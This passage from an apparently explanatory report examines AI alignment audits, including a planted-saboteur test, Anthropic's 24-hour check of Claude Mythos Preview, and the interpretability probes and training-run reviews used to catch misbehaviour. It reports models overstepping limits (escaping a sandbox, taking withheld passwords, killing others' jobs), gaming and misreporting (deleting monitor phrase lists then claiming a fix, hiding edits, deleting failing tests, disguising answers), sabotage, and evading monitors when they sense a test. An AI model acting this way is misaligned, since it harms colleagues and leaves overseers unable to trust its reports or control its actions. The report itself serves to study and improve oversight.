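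He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. He wrote of the saboteurs, "Would try hard to block broad deployment."

Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It deleted the lists of suspicious phrases the monitor searched for, then reported that it had fixed the problem. In another transcript, a saboteur correctly refused an employee's unauthorised request to release a model, and only its private reasoning revealed a problem. There it described a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether refusing would earn it more freedom to do so later.

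Bowman's comment, the closest the experiment came to a deployment decision, describes an attempt to persuade others. It is also about broad deployment, but these models did their damage inside the company. Only an audit before internal use, like the one Anthropic later ran on Claude Mythos Preview, could have prevented that damage.

Five correct answers are encouraging, since coin tosses would get all five right only 3% of the time. But only two of the models were benign, so the test gives much less evidence about false alarms. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still clear both a quarter of the time, and with the invented figures used earlier, such an audit could never change a release. Bowman also had some doubts about the benign models. Sonnet 4.5 Internal, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report, and he could not find a second clear example. In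 a real audit he would have investigated further, which might have taken longer than the two hours he had.

### How averages hid the saboteurs

Without Bowman, the automated audit exposed only the model with the most extreme sabotage. Yet the agent had drawn incriminating behaviour out of all three saboteurs, and the scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always identified it correctly. The agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into average scores and one overall report, neither of which distinguished the two subtle saboteurs from the benign models.

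Suppose, for example, that 20 of a model's 2,100 transcripts contain obvious sabotage and score 9 out of 10, while the others average 3. Those 20 raise the model's average by less than 0.06 points. If scores typically vary by two points from one transcript to another, chance alone would often produce a difference that large between two identical models. But if an auditor sorted the transcripts by score, those 20 would be near the top of the list.

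All five models also misbehaved in erratic ways unrelated to sabotage, which gave the agent many other things to report. The saboteurs' averages would have stood out against those of the ordinary, well-behaved Sonnet 4.5, and Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would then have succeeded by itself. But the two benign models' averages were also well above the ordinary model's, so an alarm set at that level could have flagged all five models.

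Averages work better for a flaw that affects most conversations. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Petri's "concerning" score separated the two groups almost perfectly. The score for bizarre behaviour hardly separated them at all in two of the three model sizes, although Bowman found many of the incriminating transcripts by looking at high scores on that dimension. An auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is therefore has good reason to check the highest scores on several dimensions. Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting the share of severe failures separately, because a good average can conceal them.

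Petri can do some of this automatically. It averages scores across repeated runs of a seed by default, but users can set it to keep the highest. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues generated about 318 Petri transcripts per model and gave their agent the 50 with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour, but the agent did slightly worse with them than with ordinary chat alone. Selecting the worst transcripts seems to help only when the reader can recognise what matters in them.

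### The cost of reading

Reading 2,100 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks. At that pace, Bowman could have read 12 of the five models' roughly 10,500 transcripts in two hours. He presumably skimmed many more, but he still depended on the judge's scores to choose them.

His two hours, at $200 an hour, cost $400, while the conversations for five models would cost about $17,000 by the estimate above. Expert reading is still the scarce resource in the audit. A developer can double the number of conversations by paying for more computing, but it can't double the number of experienced auditors in the week before a launch, because the reader has to know the company's work well enough to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

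The decision rule gives a rough idea of what that reading might be worth. Suppose the agent alone catches a third of flawed models, the agent and a person together catch all of them, and both raise false alarms on 5% of sound models. With the earlier stakes, the agent's audit is worth $7.8 million before costs and the joint audit $33.1 million. The difference of about $25 million would justify delaying a release by eight days for the reading. Three saboteurs are far too few to establish these detection rates, but two hours of reading would be worthwhile even if the gain were much smaller.

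### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

The test's main weakness is that the saboteurs were overt. Nobody had trained them to hide their goal or to behave well when a task looked like a test. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that their audit would detect a Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

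The training method may also have made the saboteurs unusually likely to reveal their plans. When the researchers started a sentence with "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur completed it with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Bowman did not find this during the game. Outside auditors often could not try this technique today because users can no longer write the beginning of an answer for many leading models.

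The AuditBench agent mostly failed on the hardest group of models trained to conceal their behaviour, so Petri would probably do worse against a saboteur that hid its goal. Neither experiment measures how much worse it would do.

Researchers have made more progress on evaluation awareness. In one test, a model sees a Petri transcript next to a transcript of real use and picks the more realistic one. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the Petri transcript half the time. In earlier work that Ahlqvist and colleagues cite, models picked it only about 5% of the time. To make its audits more realistic, Anthropic gave the auditor a library of real instructions, tool descriptions and program code, so that it had less to invent.

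Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's actions before the target saw it. In the main version, the auditor writes 12 candidate actions per turn, and the copy comments on eight and compares them in pairs to pick the most realistic. The share of Petri transcripts that passed as more realistic rose from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6 as the target, and from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8. Because the audited model helps design its own test, a deceptive model could deliberately give bad advice, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

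More realistic conversations cost $19 to $34 each, 18 to 29 times the basic price. An audit of 2,100 such conversations would cost about $40,000 to $71,000, far less than the cost of a day's delay. The added time could matter more than the added cost. Gaps between the target's turns sometimes exceeded five minutes, and at that rate a 30-turn conversation takes over two and a half hours. A developer would have to run hundreds of these conversations at once to finish the audit within a day.

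Realism also changed what the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but went along with similar harm when the auditor built it gradually into routine work. GPT-5.5 looked better in the realistic audits, which no longer provoked drastic acts such as emailing a regulator without permission. A cheap, unrealistic audit can therefore miss some faults and exaggerate others. When the researchers spent a similar amount on longer conversations instead, they found more bad behaviour, but in less realistic situations. They prefer longer conversations for exposing faults in current models, because these models rarely seem to behave well just for a test. If that changes, they would prefer the realistic audits.

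None of these studies repeats the saboteur test with steadier benign models or with a saboteur whose only sabotage is slightly poor work. Such a saboteur would be especially difficult for Petri to catch, because each flaw would look like an honest mistake and no single transcript would prove sabotage. Auditors would have to measure its average performance over many tasks and know how well it could have done. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this effectively, and they describe their dedicated tests for it as fairly limited.

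## The 24-hour check before internal use of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, a month after the test with planted saboteurs, Anthropic introduced an audit before internal use. For 24 hours, the company kept an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, out of the tools that would let the model act on the company's systems, while a team looked for signs of misalignment. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24. Over the following weeks, the model did several worrying things that the team had not seen during the check.

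### Why Anthropic added the gate

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff could previously use a new version of a model as soon as evaluations during its training suggested it was ready. They could immediately connect it to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs, and use "auto mode", where software instead of a person approves many of the model's actions.

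A misaligned model with that kind of access could do lasting harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses several dangers, including a model planting backdoors in the company's code, tampering with the training data of later models, or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Mythos Preview would be able to try most of these because staff planned to use it widely as an autonomous agent. Its abilities also grew so much during training that Anthropic no longer wanted to rely on the old routine.

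### How the team spent the day

Only a small testing group had access to the model during the 24 hours. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel, including an expanded Petri-style automated audit. They repeated the audit after altering the model's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested.

Several assessments measured abilities that would help a model escape oversight. The team tested how well the model could carry out a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It measured how much the model could work out in a single pass through its network, since that reasoning leaves no text to read. It also checked whether the model was sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose, in evaluations of dangerous abilities.

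In the most realistic assessment, the team gave the new model a week of requests that employees had made to coding agents, and an automated monitor examined what it did. Meanwhile, security specialists tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys, and others reviewed its recent behaviour in training.

The team then combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. Anthropic's account mentions no result that would have automatically blocked internal use. Those leaders presumably also wanted a better model for their own research, so the check was less independent than one in which outsiders could veto the model's use.

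A check like this is cheap. If two people worked on each of 12 assessments for 12 hours, the check took 288 hours of work, which would cost about $58,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. The delay may also have had little effect. Employees had to use an older model for one more day. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to the public six weeks later, and nothing suggests that it would have done so a day sooner without the check.

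### Approval, with some warning signs

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own and recommended going ahead with internal use. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test, testers gave it malicious standing instructions, and it told the user about them instead of following them.

But the check also showed that the model was clearly better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing. It was better at reasoning without writing its steps down, which made it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving a readable trace. At times it misrepresented its work, claiming steps it had not taken or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic judged that these faults were still detectable, though the model's competence made them harder to spot.

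These findings did not change the decision. The company calls the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks, and earlier models that the company used every day had already shown faults like invented steps. But the findings gave the team an early view of problems that it studied at greater length before the April announcement.

### What appeared in internal use

After February 24, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved early versions of the model.

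One researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful, and the model shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite explicit warnings to be careful. Another version of the model posted an employee's internal code on a public web page. In several cases, the model searched the memory of running programs and found passwords or access keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it.

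The model sometimes tried to hide what it had done. After finding a way to edit files without permission, one version made sure its edits would not appear in the record of changes. Another obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate.

The best-known incident happened in a test of a version already in internal use. A simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer with very limited internet access, and to message the researcher in charge. The model did so, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of the escape on several obscure but public websites.

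Anthropic measured how often such behaviour occurred with an automated system that reviews records of the model's work afterwards. The table gives the rates and how much ordinary use an observer would need to see for a 95% chance of catching at least one example, which is roughly 3/r for a behaviour that occurs at rate r. A completion is a single response from the model.

| Behaviour | Measured rate | Needed for a 95% chance of one example |
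|---|---|---|
| Getting round a restriction to finish a task | Under 0.01% of completions | Over 30,000 completions |
| Starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions | Over 30,000 completions |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a software flaw and then reporting it as a discovery | Under 0.0002% of completions | Over 1.5 million completions |
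| Putting confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions | Over 1.5 million completions |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million Claude Code transcripts | Over 3 million transcripts |

Anthropic believes that the model was taking reckless shortcuts in the tasks people gave it, with no hidden goal. If so, the check's main conclusion was correct. The team had looked for signs that the model had its own agenda, but the trouble came from its being too determined to finish its assignments.

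### Why the check missed it

Almost any test that lasted a day would have missed the rarest behaviours. If the check had included about 2,100 conversations, as many as the audit of each model in the saboteur test, and each had run the full 30 turns, it would have produced about 63,000 completions. A behaviour that occurs in 0.0002% of completions would have had about a 12% chance of appearing even once.

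The tests did not resemble the work in which the model misbehaved, and this was probably a larger problem than the rarity of the misbehavior. At a rate of 0.01%, the same 63,000 completions would almost certainly include an attempt to get around a restriction, though the true rate was somewhat lower. The model tended to break rules during long sessions on networked computers, often because a fault or a missing permission had blocked it. Such sessions are hard for an automated auditor to simulate convincingly.

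Replaying a week of real requests avoided part of this problem, but those requests came from people working with older models. Once employees had Mythos Preview, they gave it harder tasks and more freedom and checked on it less often, so the replay could hardly have covered how they would use it.

Anthropic had limited access to a few people so that a dangerous model could do little harm, but it found in a later review that so few people could not reproduce the variety of work the whole company would bring to the model. The deadline also encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures. The team lost some of the 24 hours to repairing tests, and Anthropic recommended avoiding this by rehearsing the tests on an earlier version of the model.

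More days of testing would therefore have helped, but perhaps not much, because a week of the same tests would have produced more transcripts of the same artificial situations. Giving more employees access each day, under close monitoring, would probably have revealed more, because real work creates situations that testers don't think of.

Monitored use did lead Anthropic to adjust the model's training several times with these incidents in mind, and to add new controls after the model exposed confidential material. Anthropic also urged its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm. It saw no severe incidents of this kind in the final version, though it says the tendency has not completely disappeared.

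### The separate decision to restrict the model

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available and would instead give access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. The alignment check had little to do with this decision. Anthropic restricted the model largely because of what other people could do with its hacking skills, although by almost every measure the company had, it was its best-aligned model so far.

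The usual quick tests were of little help in judging those skills. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, in all ten attempts at each, so the test could not show how far its abilities exceeded the challenges. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. This was a clear improvement but gave little reason to withhold a product.

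The stronger evidence came from attacks on real programs. In one test, models were given crashes from an older version of Firefox and had to turn one into a working attack on the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Mythos Preview exploited four of the underlying flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. Mythos Preview also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In tests by an outside group, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

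Collecting this evidence probably took weeks. Internal use began 42 days before the announcement, and some tests may have begun earlier, on versions still in training. The Firefox test took less time to prepare because Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes during an earlier project with Mozilla, the browser's developer.

Anthropic states that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. The evidence persuaded the company to give up general sales of its best model, although no rule required it to.

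The restriction also gave Anthropic time to develop safeguards. Nine weeks later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model with slightly stronger hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a probe screens all traffic for signs of hacking and passes suspicious requests to a second classifier. If the system flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic released a version without these blocks, Claude Mythos 5, only to trusted partners.

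### What became of the check

Anthropic promised to repeat the check for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools employees actually use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section titled "Pre-internal-deployment review process", so some form of the check probably survived. The title doesn't show whether the review still takes a day, or whether it has ever stopped or delayed a model. Unlike the system card for Mythos Preview, the cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no separate section on the review. It is also unclear whether Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in September and November, went through it.

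Anthropic made its wider alignment testing more realistic for Mythos 5 by using real sandboxes and its own code in some audits, which the model apparently found hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Monitored internal use still revealed strange behaviour. In one case, Mythos 5 agents that had accidentally been given the same workspace shut down each other's programs and disguised their own to protect them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again puts the rate of such workarounds below 0.01% of completions.

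The need for a check before internal use has grown. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which had not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests. Those tests normally accompany a release, so if employees use a model that the company has no immediate plans to release, a check before internal use may be the only thorough review it receives.

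### What a one-day check is worth

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, calls the 24-hour review an important and overlooked detail. The case for the review is largely practical. The old practice had no separate review before internal use, and a company that wants to start using its best model is much more likely to accept a wait of a day than a month.

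A check this short doesn't have to be very accurate to be worthwhile. With the invented figures used earlier, one day's delay and the audit fee cost $3.5 million. If the check wrongly flagged 5% of sound models, it would need to catch about 22% of flawed ones to pay for itself. The real threshold may be lower, since a day without internal use probably costs less than a day's delay to a commercial launch.

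The danger is that people will trust a clean result too much. If a check catches 22% of flawed models, a clean result should lower the estimated chance of a serious flaw only from 2% to about 1.6%. Someone who mistook the check for an audit that catches 80% would put the chance at 0.4%, and might then give the model permissions it should not have.

This case shows some signs of misplaced confidence. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first used them, and employees later gave the model more freedom than its predecessors. But the company attributes that freedom to the model's reliability in testing and everyday work, and under the old practice it would have put the same version into the same systems a day earlier. Anthropic also found most of the problems through monitoring, which it kept running after the clean result.

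On this evidence, the check was worth doing, provided that monitoring followed it. Monitoring reads transcripts after the event, so it is best suited to harms that can be undone. If a model shuts down a colleague's evaluation, monitoring can catch it and the colleague can run the evaluation again. Monitoring is much less useful once a model has sent its own weights to a stranger. The security specialists' attempts to provoke theft of weights and keys were therefore probably a better use of the 24 hours than a search for rare shortcuts, which monitoring could find later before they did much harm.

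That arrangement fails if the monitor doesn't cover all of the model's work. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August document, lists an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" as one of its subjects. Nobody would have been watching agents like those for problems the one-day check had missed.

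## Interpretability readings and checks run during training

The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview relied mostly on what the model wrote and did. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and its text may give no sign of this. Interpretability researchers look for such signs in the model's activations. Anthropic has used activation readings in its pre-release assessments since September 2025. It now also takes them during training, when engineers can still correct a fault without delaying the launch.

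### White-box checks before a release

Anthropic published a white-box audit of this kind with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved well in the company's tests, but in about 13% of the automated audit's transcripts it wrote that it might be in a test. Researchers wanted to know how much of the good behaviour depended on that suspicion. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's features at different points in its later training and found that features for fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger. When they weakened such features and ran tests again, the model behaved worse in some of them. Part of its good record therefore probably came from recognising the tests, but Anthropic still released the model.

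Researchers call this intervention steering. They take a direction v that represents a concept and add it to the activations x while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv.

Steering with a positive α strengthens the concept, and a negative α weakens it. An auditor can use steering to check whether a concept affects behaviour or only correlates with it.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It also trained an earlier version of the model as an "activation verbalizer", which describes the activations at one word fragment in ordinary language. Anthropic applied both tools to records of the model's worst behaviour.

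The readings helped to distinguish accidental from deliberate misbehaviour. In the incident where the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation problem and then disguised it, no worrying feature was active when it wrote the database search that returned the answer, which suggests that the search was an honest mistake. Features for cheating became active after the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion followed when the model widened its stated margin of error. Someone reading only the transcript might have blamed the model for the search as well. Such evidence can reduce false alarms, and it shows engineers which part of the behaviour needs correcting.

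When the model searched a running program's memory for passwords, features for security risk and features for persisting after a failure were both active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

Neither tool shows plainly what a model intends. The verbalizer's output can include invented details, so Anthropic gives weight to a theme only when it recurs, preferably at several points in the text. Features can also mislead. When researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model stopped searching for passwords because it refused the task as unsafe. When they weakened the feature, the model also stopped searching, but because the idea never came up. An auditor who sees that the feature is active therefore can't tell from that alone whether it makes the model more or less likely to search for passwords.

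The alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, including the white-box work, took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, 600 hours would cost $120,000. Some of this can start before the final model exists, as work on the autoencoder did, but interpreting a strange reading takes an expert with time to investigate it.

The checks have continued with later models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was aware of breaking rules while it took reckless actions. The system card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on white-box analysis. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that system card part by part.

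### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Anthropic's most quoted white-box result is that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural audit. Researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, because the model often stores information there about its upcoming answer. A language model graded the verbalizer's descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview saw the situation as an evaluation.

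The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published a much higher figure in December 2026. In 96% of test episodes, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The result depends heavily on what counts as suspicion and on how much text the researchers treat as one case, so it does not show that suspicion more than tripled between the two models.

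| Model and setting | What counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's audit | Any sign of suspecting a test, written or internal | One turn | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's audit | Internal signs that the model did not write down | One conversation | 29% |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's audit | Internal signs | One investigation, which can contain dozens of conversations | Over 50% |
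| Mythos Preview, ordinary coding work | Internal signs | One turn | 0.3% |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audit | Internal suspicion that shaped a choice | One transcript | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2 before release, UK AISI's test | Considering whether it is in an evaluation | One test episode | 96% |

Longer units give higher figures because suspicion has more chances to appear in them. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing suspicion, a four-turn conversation would show it 27% of the time and a 40-turn episode 96% of the time. Real turns are not independent, since a model that has become suspicious will probably remain so. But the calculation shows that unit length alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 29% and 96%.

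The tests also used different scenarios, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. In earlier work, UK AISI used another measure, asking models directly to tell its test scenarios from records of real use. All the models it tested could do so reliably, but a model may have this ability without using it during a test.

Models seem to be growing more suspicious that they are being tested. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 compares with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 on the same scale, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. In the limitations of its August Risk Report, the company acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

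The models rarely show this suspicion in ordinary work. Anthropic looked at about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions with Mythos Preview and found internal signs of it in seven. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports a similar contrast from other readings, with unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests, 26% of coding benchmarks and less than 1% of normal use. Anthropic points out that real work with higher stakes might arouse more suspicion, but the gap is large enough to show that many tests still look like tests to the models.

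### What suspicion does to the detection rate

As a simplification, treat an audit as a single test that the model either recognises or does not. Let a be the chance that it does. The audit's detection rate is then

s = a × s(recognised) + (1 − a) × s(unrecognised).

Suppose an audit catches 80% of flawed models that don't recognise they are being audited and 20% of those that do. These rates are invented, as are the stakes in the decision rule. If models recognise the audit 29% of the time, the overall detection rate is about 63%, and the audit can justify about six days of delay instead of eight. If they recognise it 96% of the time, the detection rate drops to 22%, and the audit can justify only one day.

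If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, even 96% awareness does not distort the audit's results. The change in behaviour therefore matters more than awareness itself, but researchers measure it much less often. Anthropic measured it for an earlier version of Mythos Preview by weakening the model's internal signs of suspicion. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. This suggests that awareness had made the model look only slightly safer in the audit.

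Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable models in a setting that tempts them to cheat, and in some runs added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, cheating fell from 57% to 53% of runs for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. Ten runs would have a 98% chance of exposing at least one case of cheating at the 34% rate, but only a 52% chance at the 7% rate. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the added line is far more explicit than the hints in a typical audit.

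The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts where the readings connected suspicion to a concrete choice. That makes it more relevant than a count of suspicious thoughts, but it doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse. cheema criticises the system card for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Because of the same uncertainty, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improved behaviour of newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

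Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. An auditor who dismissed every such case as play-acting would lower the false-alarm rate but miss real failures.

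### How a probe works and what it costs

The verbalizer is a full-sized language model, so running it on every word of every transcript would be expensive. A probe is a much cheaper way to look for one property, such as lying. To train one, researchers collect examples with the property and examples without it, run the model on all of them and save the activations from one layer. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that

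P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for the examples with the property and close to 0 for the others. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other and use the difference as w.

Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness from positive examples that said the situation was a test and negative examples that described the same situation without saying so. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, possibly because it learned to recognise text about tests, which is easier than recognising an unstated suspicion of being tested. Anthropic had more confidence in cases that both the probe and the verbalizer flagged.

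Running a probe takes very little computing. For a layer with 10,000 activations in a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 100 billion, ten million times as many. This assumes the activations are already available because the model has just produced the text. If an auditor has only stored transcripts, the model must process them again, which takes far more computing than the probe. Saving the activations in advance avoids this but takes storage space. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for 2,100 conversations of 30,000 tokens each would fill about 1.3 terabytes.

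The published figures for computing use in production are for misuse filters, which also have to screen a great deal of text for something rare. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter that used separate language models to check inputs and outputs. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. In January 2026 the company published a successor that begins with a probe, as the hacking filter on Claude Fable 5 does. The successor added about 1% and refused 0.05% of ordinary production traffic. Google DeepMind also uses probes in its Gemini models. Its *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, and that pairing a probe with a language model gave the best accuracy for little computing.

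Running a probe during an audit takes almost no compute. Most of the work is in finding realistic examples to train it on and checking whether it still works on a new version of the model. A probe trained on short examples is most likely to fail on text like long agent sessions, which is also where Mythos Preview behaved worst.

### Reviewing the training run

In the later stages of training, a model attempts a huge number of tasks and receives a score for each. These attempts are the most abundant evidence of how a new model behaves, and they are available before anyone uses it for real work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of this process. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and several researchers read the results at many points during training.

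If the sample was 300,000 transcripts averaging 10,000 tokens, reading it once would cost $15,000 at $5 per million tokens, plus the cost of writing the summaries. That is more than four times the earlier estimate for an audit of 2,100 conversations, but the sample has over 140 times as many transcripts.

The most notable discovery was that the model sometimes bypassed network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At these rates, a sample of 300,000 episodes would include about 150 attempts and 30 successes. An audit of 2,100 conversations would include only about one attempt on average, and none about a third of the time.

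The tool also flagged episodes in which the model gave itself more access when it hit an obstacle, for example by reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface. This occurred in about 0.2% of episodes. Other transcripts showed the model deleting failing tests, inventing missing data, citing sources it had not read, or repeating a failed action hundreds of times. Anthropic saw no sign of a consistent hidden goal.

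The review's findings resemble the later incidents in internal use. The method for getting round the network restrictions matched the one in the sandbox escape. Anthropic had some concern about the findings at the time, but it could not tell how the behaviour would carry over to real work and did not foresee how serious it would become.

Anthropic also monitored activations during training, on a larger scale than before. An automated system identified autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. At intervals, researchers sampled transcripts, recorded the highest activation of each feature, and flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was merely reading or writing fiction about deception. People reviewed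 the most worrying of the rest.

With 50 features and 100,000 ordinary transcripts, a threshold at the top 1% would raise about 50,000 flags, with some transcripts flagged more than once. The method is practical only because software removes most of the flags before a person looks at them.

One flagged episode exposed a mistake by the developers. The model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. As it planned this, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid and would have earned a good score, so a check of the model's output alone would probably have passed the episode. Anthropic worried that rewarding the solution would teach the model to ignore restrictions it internally represented as moral ones.

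In a few episodes, readings suggested that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, and in one of them how to hide certain actions from the grader, while writing nothing about it. Reviewers who depend on a model's written reasoning can miss such cases, and may miss them more often in future. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected.

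### Persona features and persona vectors

In 2025 researchers found that examining a model's internals during training could give early warning of emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) traced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o partly to a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active in text by morally dubious characters. When the researchers varied the share of incorrect answers in the training data, the feature in some cases grew stronger with only 5% incorrect data, while the behavioural test still found no misalignment. One model trained on insecure code needed only 30 training steps on 120 good examples to return to 0% on the misalignment test.

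*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for a trait chosen in advance. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The result is a vector v for the trait. After further training, they calculate how far the model's average activations h have moved along it:

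shift = (h(after) − h(before)) · v / ‖v‖.

The paper tested this on two small open models with vectors for evil, flattery and making up facts. The correlation between the shift and the trait's strength in the model's answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, so the shift accounted for 58% to 94% of the variation. Measuring the shift takes far less work than generating and grading thousands of answers at every checkpoint.

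Both studies used training data that the researchers had deliberately made bad, and a large developer's data is much more varied. Anthropic's later work on Mythos Preview gives some evidence from a leading model. Steering the model towards vectors for careful character types, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" had the opposite effect, which Anthropic had not expected. In ordinary sessions, the vectors for careful character types also tended to be less active just before a destructive action.

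The same work suggests that tracking one feature through a whole training run may be unreliable. The effect of individual features on behaviour often changed during training, and Anthropic found no clear relationship between a feature's effect and how much its activation had shifted. A rising reading could therefore mean different things early and late in training. In some cases a simple text search of the training data was more useful, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the bad behaviour. Persona vectors look promising for flagging checkpoints to investigate, but there is too little evidence to judge a checkpoint by them.

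### False alarms in repeated checks

A developer that checks a model throughout training has to allow for repetition. If each check has a false-alarm rate f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks of a sound model is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

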